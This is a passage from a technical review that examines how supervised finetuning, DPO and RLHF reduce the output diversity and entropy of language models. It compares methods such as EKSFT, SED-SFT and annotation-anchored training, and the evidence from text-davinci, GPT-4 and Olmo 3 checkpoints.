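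In Chen and colleagues' experiments, DFT made a Llama model's answers to competition problems more alike than ordinary finetuning did, with a Self-BLEU of 51.3 compared with 43.1. The DFT model was more accurate at first, averaging 25.4% over eight benchmarks, compared with 22.3% for the model from ordinary finetuning. But after further training with reinforcement learning, the DFT model reached 31.0% and the other model reached 35.7%. Chen and colleagues argue that DFT had left too little variety for reinforcement learning to explore.

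### KL and entropy terms on selected tokens

Liu, Sun and colleagues developed EKSFT, which adds a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to supervised finetuning, but only on some tokens. At each step, it selects the 20% of tokens where the model is most uncertain and the 20% where the model has moved furthest from the original. The two groups overlap, so together they cover about 27% of tokens on average. On these tokens, EKSFT applies the penalty and the bonus instead of training the model to imitate the data. It uses the ordinary loss on the rest.

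The two added terms have equal weights, and this allows a simple calculation of their effect. At a selected position, they are

0.05 · KL(π||ref) − 0.05 · H(π)

which is smallest when π is proportional to the square root of ref. So the terms pull the model toward a flattened version of the original model, with more entropy than the original had. For original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy at the optimum is 1.08 nats instead of 1.03. This is the same separation of the two weights that researchers have proposed for RLHF, moved into supervised finetuning.

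Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for eight epochs on 3,000 mathematical solutions, far more repetition than in the other experiments. They also tried adding both terms to the ordinary loss on every token. They compared success rates rather than entropies. The table gives averages over four sets of competition problems.

| Training | 4B, one attempt | 4B, best of 32 | 8B, one attempt | 8B, best of 32 |
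|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.7% | 55.8% | 31.2% | 60.6% |
| Ordinary SFT | 41.0% | 63.3% | 39.1% | 70.4% |
| SFT with both terms on every token | 39.2% | 63.6% | 40.5% | 66.2% |
| EKSFT | 41.7% | 68.4% | 43.1% | 71.8% |

"Best of 32" is the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts. Ordinary finetuning raised it, because a model that is right more often needs fewer attempts to succeed. On one of the problem sets, however, the original 8B model overtook its finetuned version after about 140 attempts. The finetuned model found common solutions more reliably, but the original model eventually solved problems that the finetuned model did not.

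The experiment in the third row comes closest to directly testing the Conjecture argument, because it adds the supposedly missing KL penalty to ordinary finetuning. The penalty produced no consistent gain. The 4B model solved about as many problems in 32 attempts as before and fewer on a single attempt, while the 8B model solved fewer in 32 attempts. But the penalty weights were small, and the model was still learning to imitate every token.

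EKSFT did better on all four averages, although its lead over ordinary finetuning for the 8B model with 32 attempts per problem amounts to about two problems on one of the smaller sets. When Liu and colleagues removed the entropy bonus, the share of problems solved in 32 attempts on the hardest set fell from 50.0% to 36.7% for the 4B model and to 40.0% for the 8B model. Removing the KL penalty had a smaller effect on that share (46.7% and 50.0%), but lowered single-attempt accuracy on another set by 4 to 5 points. In this method, the entropy bonus seems to have been mainly responsible for preserving variety, while the KL penalty helped preserve accuracy.

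The choice of tokens mattered a great deal. Raising the share of tokens in each EKSFT group from 20% to 40% cut the 4B model's single-attempt accuracy on one test set from 45.7% to 35.0%. Choosing 10% of tokens at random had the same effect. Many tokens in a mathematical solution, such as the digits of a sum, have only one acceptable value, so spreading probability over other values doesn't help.

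SED-SFT applies a similar idea without a reference model. It finds positions where the two most likely tokens together hold relatively little probability, and adds the following term to the ordinary loss there:

(p − ½)²

Here p is the probability the model gives the token in the data. Chen and colleagues say that this term pushes p toward 0.5, but that is true only of the term on its own. At the weight they used, the sum of this term and the ordinary loss is still lowest when p is 1. The term does weaken the push toward certainty when p is high, cancelling 72% of the pull from the ordinary loss at p = 0.9. A model trained with SED-SFT on one response per prompt would still have no entropy at the optimum, so the method preserves entropy only if training stops before then.

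After finetuning on mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a Self-BLEU of 35.6 with SED-SFT and 43.1 without it (lower scores mean more diverse outputs). SED-SFT slightly reduced average accuracy, from 22.3% to 22.0% for Llama and from 43.3% to 42.3% for the Qwen model. After reinforcement learning, the SED-SFT versions were more accurate on average, by 2.1 points for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen.

The Llama result depends heavily on the share of positions that receive the extra term, which Chen and colleagues set at about 30%. At 20% or 50%, the lead over the ordinary loss after reinforcement learning fell to less than 0.1 points, and at 80% the ordinary loss was ahead. The gain in diversity is more convincing than the gain in final accuracy.

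### Leaving the choice of content alone

Annotation-anchored training, the method in the last column of the story table, preserved the most variety of content without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Springer and colleagues put short tags before each pretraining passage to describe its topic, setting, people and so on. The model learns to predict the tags and then the text that fits them. Each finetuning response also has tags, but the loss skips them, so the model learns how to answer given a topic, and nothing in the finetuning data directly trains it to make some topics more likely than others. When it answers a prompt, it writes its own tags first.

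For the 2.5-billion-parameter model, this prevented about 85% of the loss in the story score. On the narrow SimpleStories datasets, the variety of the model's topics depended much less on the data than under ordinary finetuning, and the variety of its personas hardly depended on the data.

Task performance barely changed. The two versions differed by at most 1.4 points at every size on an average of nine benchmarks, and by about a point or less on GSM8K. However, the method needs annotated pretraining. When Springer and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter model ordinary pretraining and used tags only in finetuning, its story score was 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 for ordinary finetuning. A developer who starts from somebody else's base model would therefore get less than half of the benefit. Generating text without the tags also removed most or all of the benefit.

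The method targets the part of the response that contains the variety. A KL penalty on whole responses does not distinguish a change of topic from a change of punctuation, whereas masking the tags lets the model change its style and format as much as the data require.

### Adapters, replay and plain KL penalties

The increases in Self-BLEU in the first table all came from finetuning with low-rank adapters. Li, Chen and colleagues used adapters for several models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and GEM still outperformed the ordinary loss. Adapters may preserve more variety than full finetuning, but testing that would require training the same model both ways.

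Studies of replay and plain KL penalties have mostly measured what a model retains, as with InstructGPT, or how far it moves from its starting point, as in the software-agent experiments by Li, Liang and colleagues. Neither measure shows whether these methods help a model keep more ways of solving a task.

### Does the missing penalty explain the loss?

Ordinary finetuning usually has no KL penalty. Li, Chen and colleagues call the plain cross-entropy loss the de facto choice, and the researchers who propose KL or entropy terms all present them as departures from it. Such terms remain uncommon partly because of the extra computation. A KL penalty needs predictions from a second model during training, and Chen and colleagues avoided a reference model partly because a related method that uses one requires much more computation.

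The lack of a KL penalty does not explain the measured loss of diversity well. GEM, TOFU and annotation-anchored training all preserved diversity without penalising distance from the base model, while the KL and entropy terms that Liu and colleagues applied to every token did not reliably improve the model's success at solving problems when given many attempts. The SimpleStories runs show that two models with no penalty can end up with very different entropies because their data differ.

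A strong enough penalty could still have prevented much of the loss of diversity, since the optimum under a forward KL penalty with a β of 1 keeps at least half of the base model's entropy on the training prompts. The KL term in EKSFT has a weight of 0.05, which is far too small to test this. But a β of 1 would also give the base model's responses, including the rambling ones that developers use finetuning to remove, as much weight as the demonstrations. More varied demonstrations would avoid this trade-off, because the model could match its data closely and still give varied answers.

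## Comparisons of released models before and after training

The Conjecture argument was first made to explain a difference between released models. Anyone can sample from such models without paying to train them, and their outputs reflect full-scale training. However, developers seldom change only one thing between releases.

### The text-davinci models

How strongly text-davinci-002 favoured particular numbers depended on the prompt. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus asked for random numbers in many ways. For the range from 0 to 100, the model's favourite was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%. People are poor at picking random numbers, so the model might have been imitating them. Janus therefore tried prompts about the roll of a fair die, and the model favoured the highest number. But when the prompt imitated a Python session, text-davinci-002 spread its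 answers more evenly than the older model davinci. Putting the same code inside a chat was much less effective at evening out the answers. Janus observed that prompts phrased as questions or instructions were very likely to cause collapse.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compared three OpenAI models: the base model code-davinci-002, the finetuned text-davinci-002 and the RLHF model text-davinci-003. The post plotted the entropy of each model's next token on four prompts, two of which came from Janus. The other two were a Python session and a shell command. text-davinci-002 collapsed on both of Janus's prompts, but the base model didn't consistently have more entropy than the other two models across the four prompts. On a fifth prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random between 1 and 100", the base model had the lowest entropy of the three.

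The result for the fifth prompt is weak by the post's own account, because text-davinci-002 seemed not to answer it with a number in that range. The entropies were also uncertain, because OpenAI's interface didn't give the probability of every token. For example, if 10% of the probability lies on tokens other than the numbers, it adds 0.23 nats to the entropy when it is all on one token and 1.31 nats when it is spread evenly over 50,000. The post's uncertainty bars show this range.

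The first version of the post wrongly treated davinci as the base model for both later models. Commenters pointed out that they descended from code-davinci-002, as Janus had suspected in a 2022 footnote. The error mattered because davinci had by far the lowest entropy on some prompts, which seemed to show that a base model could be the most collapsed. One author first replied that code-davinci-002 had no such clear case, then revised the post to make code-davinci-002 the main comparison.

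One result in the revised post still relies on davinci. Janus had asked text-davinci-002 to continue a story narrated by a lawyer hired by an AI system, and the narrator kept walking out after a few lines. When the Conjecture researchers gave davinci a similar prompt, the narrator left in six of ten continuations, and three others got stuck in repetitive loops. This suggests that the ending wasn't unique to finetuned models. But the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which turns odds of 2 to 1 between two tokens into odds of 10 to 1, so ten similar continuations are weak evidence of how varied the model's output was at a temperature of 1.

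The post also considered whether text-davinci-002 had copied a collapse caused by RLHF, which could have happened if RLHF models wrote some of the samples OpenAI used to finetune it. The post judged this unlikely because text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, generally showed no collapse. But text-davinci-003 came out after text-davinci-002, so its behaviour is poor evidence about any earlier RLHF models that wrote those samples. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether text-davinci-002 collapsed because its finetuning lacked a KL penalty or because it learned from narrow data.

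### Wedding parties and poems

All five of these prompts asked for a single number. Gwern, the pseudonymous writer behind gwern.net, was the commenter who objected that next-token entropy can fail to capture sameness of theme. His wedding-party example came from an anecdote that Janus had heard from Paul Christiano. While Christiano was at OpenAI, the team accidentally trained a GPT policy too far against a reward model for positive sentiment, and the policy steered every story toward a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the policy inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

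Gwern compared such a model to a chess grandmaster who, against a weak opponent, has many good moves that all lead to victory. He suggested measuring entropy over longer passages and comparing embeddings.

Gwern's own evidence came from an evening of generating Japanese verse. He got no usable poem from text-davinci-003, which wrote only greeting-card sentiment, while text-davinci-002 readily changed topic and even form. When one of the post's authors asked whether he thought both models collapsed, but in different cases, Gwern answered that text-davinci-002 also gave mediocre work by default but was much easier to prompt out of it.

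The author agreed that collapse was hard to measure and said the post wasn't meant to show that Janus's results were wrong. But the author's attempt to measure it with OpenAI's embeddings had failed, so the exchange ended without a decisive measurement. Gwern's ranking of the models is one experienced user's impression of one kind of writing. The wedding story is second-hand, and neither Janus nor Gwern gives the strength of any KL penalty in that run. The story shows that RLHF can collapse a model when training goes too far, but not how often this happens in practice.

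### GPT-4's calibration

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. According to the update to the Conjecture post, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the RLHF version was less well calibrated and had lower entropy over answers to test questions.

Entropy can fall because a model has learned more or because it has become overconfident, and calibration helps to distinguish the two. Suppose a model picks the right one of four options 70% of the time. If it gives its choice a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, it is calibrated, and its entropy is 0.94 nats. If it instead gives its choice 0.94 and the others 0.02 each, its entropy is 0.29 nats, even though it is no more accurate. A model that had learned more could have lower entropy and still be calibrated, so the loss of calibration in GPT-4 suggests that training removed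 some entropy that the model should have kept.

This is evidence against the claim that RLHF keeps entropy close to the base model's. It is weaker evidence that RLHF does more damage than supervised finetuning. If OpenAI finetuned GPT-4 on demonstrations before reinforcement learning, as it did with InstructGPT, the comparison includes the effects of both.

### Three lines of Olmo 3 models

Some developers of open models publish a checkpoint after every stage, which allows outsiders to measure each stage separately. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this with 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released both its weights and its training data. The versions comprise one base model and three lines of training that descend from it:

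| Line | Supervised finetuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two models | 200,000 pairs | Verifiable rewards, no KL penalty |
| Instruct | Starts from Think's finetuned model; 2.2 million examples from several sources, without reasoning | 260,000 pairs | Same as Think |
| RL-Zero (six models) | None | None | Verifiable rewards, no KL penalty |

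Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about values. They removed the reasoning from Think's responses before comparing them. Their main measure of semantic diversity was the average distance between the responses' embeddings. They also measured variety of wording, tested whether responses contradicted each other, and used the embeddings to estimate how many distinct responses each set of 16 contained.

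The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity was left after each stage, averaged over the 15 sets of tasks.

| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

In the Think line, supervised finetuning caused almost all of the loss of diversity. This seems to match the Conjecture argument's prediction for training without a KL penalty, but Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the training data, because only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated the responses. The loss was greatest on news summaries and questions about values. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, the finished Think model kept only 22% of the base model's diversity.

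The Instruct line gives some support to their explanation. Its finetuning began from the already collapsed Think model and raised semantic diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. The new examples came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Supervised finetuning has no KL penalty that could have pulled the model back toward the base. The increase is consistent with finetuning moving a model toward the diversity of its data. However, Karouzos and colleagues caution that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own, and they infer the variety of the data from its sources instead of measuring it.

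DPO then removed 23 percentage points in the Instruct line, compared with 4 in the Think line. DPO is built to keep the model close to a reference model, normally the one from the previous stage, but this didn't prevent the large loss in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little left to remove in the Think line because both the preferred and rejected responses were already close to what the model usually wrote.

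Some of the diversity that DPO removed came from poor responses. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, the average embedding distance in the Instruct line fell from 0.223 to 0.075 during DPO, while the share of summaries that a judge model rated above the reference summary rose from 20% to 95%. But on summaries of Reddit posts, the distance fell from 0.268 to 0.202 and the share fell from 72% to 70%, so DPO also removed diversity without any visible gain in quality.

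Karouzos and colleagues don't give β for either DPO stage, so it is unclear how strongly each stage held the model to its reference. *WildTrace* (2026), a study on detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, repeated the Instruct DPO stage with a β of 5, but the original developers may have used another value.

### More words and fewer stories

The results for stories support Gwern's objection. From the base model to the finished Think model, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The estimated number of distinct stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to 2.6. A researcher who counted only word sequences would conclude that training had made the stories much more varied. (The base model's low score for wording may partly come from repetition within its stories, since base models often fall into loops.)

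By the measure of contradiction, the stories remained almost as different as before, scoring 1.12 compared with 1.16. A score above 1 means that the stories contradict each other more than they agree. The estimate of distinct stories isn't independent evidence, because it uses the same embeddings as the main measure. The judge model chose Think's stories over the base model's 97% of the time, so readers who want one good story may not mind the loss of variety.

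### Reinforcement learning without a penalty

RL-Zero kept an average of 93% of the base model's semantic diversity, ranging from 71% on news summaries to 105% on a set of programming problems. It was trained without a KL penalty, so the penalty is not always necessary to preserve diversity.

But most of the RL-Zero models hadn't learned much. On school mathematics, they solved between 50% and 61% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. All six were about level with the base model on stories, as expected, since none of their rewards concerned stories. A model that has barely changed will keep most of its diversity with or without a KL penalty.

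One RL-Zero model is more informative because its developers trained it on programming for longer than the others. It solved about two thirds of HumanEval problems on its first attempt, far more than the base model. The average embedding distance between its programs was 0.439, slightly above the base model's 0.411. Among correct programs only, this distance fell from 0.123 to 0.071, but a measure that compares program structure fell only slightly, from 0.590 to 0.576. So reinforcement learning without a KL penalty greatly improved the model's skill, and whether correct solutions became less varied depends on the measure.

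The same reinforcement learning method raised semantic diversity by 4 points in the Think line and lowered it by 5 in the Instruct line. The contrast was sharper on school mathematics, where the embedding distance between Instruct's correct answers fell from 0.137 to 0.074 during reinforcement learning, while Think's, already low at 0.049, hardly changed. The best policy under a small KL penalty would preserve the variety of correct answers, so Instruct's loss is more like the drift that can happen when nothing in the objective favours one mix of correct answers over another.

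Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small recovery to the absence of a KL penalty, which they think let the model rediscover responses that earlier stages had suppressed. They recommend reinforcement learning without a penalty as a partial remedy. This is speculative, because Instruct also trained without a penalty and lost diversity, and the study includes no version of either line trained with one.

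### Wrong answers and hidden reasoning

Training can reduce diversity just by removing mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured the diversity of correct answers alone. On school mathematics, the base model's embedding distance was 0.172 over all answers and 0.135 over correct ones, compared with 0.051 and 0.050 for the finished Think model. The Think model's correct answers were therefore less than half as varied as the base model's, so removing wrong answers explains only part of the total loss of diversity.

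They estimate that 83% of the fall in diversity persisted among correct responses on a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% did on HumanEval. Lower diversity also reduces the benefit of repeated sampling. Taking a majority vote over 16 answers to each school mathematics problem raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points because its answers were already so accurate and so similar.

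They also tested whether Think's habit of reasoning before it answers had caused its lack of variety. They made the model skip the reasoning and concluded that diversity didn't recover on any task. Their figures for summaries contradict this:

| Summaries of | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
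| BBC articles (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

These figures are average embedding distances. For summaries of Reddit posts, skipping the reasoning recovered most of the diversity lost relative to the base model, but it also made the summaries worse. The judge preferred them to the reference summary 12.5% of the time, down from 38%, so some of the added variety was probably error. On mathematics and questions about values, diversity stayed low without the reasoning, which supports the broader claim that training had changed the model's choice of answers there.

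### Token-level entropy, stage by stage

Embedding distances don't measure entropy, so they aren't a direct test of the Conjecture argument. Yang and colleagues used a more relevant measure, the branching factor, which they calculate from token-level entropy. They compared base models with fully aligned ones, and also used a story-writing task to compare several open models at different stages of training.

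The checkpoints from RLHFlow and OpenRLHF, two open-source projects, are the most useful set for this question because they include a version trained with PPO, the algorithm in OpenAI's published RLHF recipes.

| Model | Branching factor | Approximate entropy per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.05 | 1.40 |
| After SFT | 2.35 | 0.85 |
| After SFT and DPO | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| After SFT and PPO | 2.17 | 0.77 |

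Supervised finetuning reduced entropy by about 0.54 nats per token, and PPO reduced it by only 0.08 more. Of the comparisons of released models, this one agrees best with the Conjecture post, since reinforcement learning left the model's entropy close to the finetuned model's. It doesn't show that a KL penalty was responsible, because Yang and colleagues don't report β or include a PPO run without a penalty.

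A version trained with repeated rounds of DPO kept more entropy than the versions trained with a single round or with PPO. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated training exposed the model to new parts of the solution space, because each round used fresh responses from the latest model and updated the reference. But PPO also learns from fresh responses, although Yang and colleagues describe it as offline, like DPO. If every round had reached its best policy at the same β, updating the reference would have had the same effect as weakening the KL penalty, and would usually have lowered the model's entropy further. The extra entropy may instead come from different preference data or from rounds that stopped well short of the best policy.

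Supervised finetuning doesn't always reduce the branching factor more than DPO does. In OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, supervised finetuning reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's branching factor by 42.3%, and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO reduced it more, by 25.6% compared with 14.9%. OLMo 2 later went through reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives the penalty's coefficient, β, as 0.05 for the 7-billion-parameter model and between 0.03 and 0.1 for the 13-billion-parameter one. But Yang and colleagues measured OLMo 2 only up to the DPO version, before the stage with the explicit penalty.

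The entropy gap between base and aligned models also depends on the task and the sampling settings. On prompts made of random characters, the base models had branching factors up to ten times as high as the aligned models'. On science questions with worked examples in the prompt, at a temperature of 0.6, Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and its aligned version 1.28, an entropy difference of 0.02 nats per token. A researcher who tested only such questions might conclude that alignment had hardly changed the model's entropy.

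### Stages that can't be separated

Many of these comparisons are biased against supervised finetuning because it comes first, when the model has the most diversity to lose. In the Instruct line of Olmo 3, supervised finetuning removed 38% of the base model's diversity, and DPO removed another 23 percentage points. But DPO started with only 62% of the base model's diversity, so it removed 37% of what was left, about the same proportion as finetuning. This calculation treats the Instruct model's finetuning as a single step from the base model, but diversity fell sharply in the Think stage and then partly recovered.

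Running reinforcement learning first, as in RL-Zero, avoids this problem, but a base model may learn less from rewards than a finetuned one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' technical report, describes larger performance gains from reinforcement learning after DPO than directly after supervised finetuning. If the order of stages affects how much a model learns, it probably also affects how much variety the model loses.

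The training data change along with the stages. Think's finetuning responses contain long reasoning and come from two models, while Instruct's come from several sources, leave out the reasoning and include examples of calling software functions. Any of these differences could have affected diversity. Karouzos and colleagues say that where the collapse occurs "co-varies" with the data, which is more careful than their conclusion that the data determine it. Each checkpoint also comes from a single training run, and repeated runs with the same settings can drift by different amounts.

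Before any of the three lines began, Olmo 3's developers gave the base model extra training on selected material, and its average score on mathematics rose from 23.5 to 59.8. Its answers to mathematics problems may already have become less varied by then. If so, a comparison that starts from this base model misses part of the loss of variety.

None of the Olmo 3 lines used the kind of RLHF that the Conjecture argument describes, with a reward model learned from human preferences and an explicit KL penalty. The text-davinci models and GPT-4 are closer, but OpenAI hasn't published the penalty coefficient, the reference model or the full training data for any of them. OpenAI also began withdrawing code-davinci-002 soon after the Conjecture post appeared, so other researchers had little chance to repeat the comparison with more prompts.
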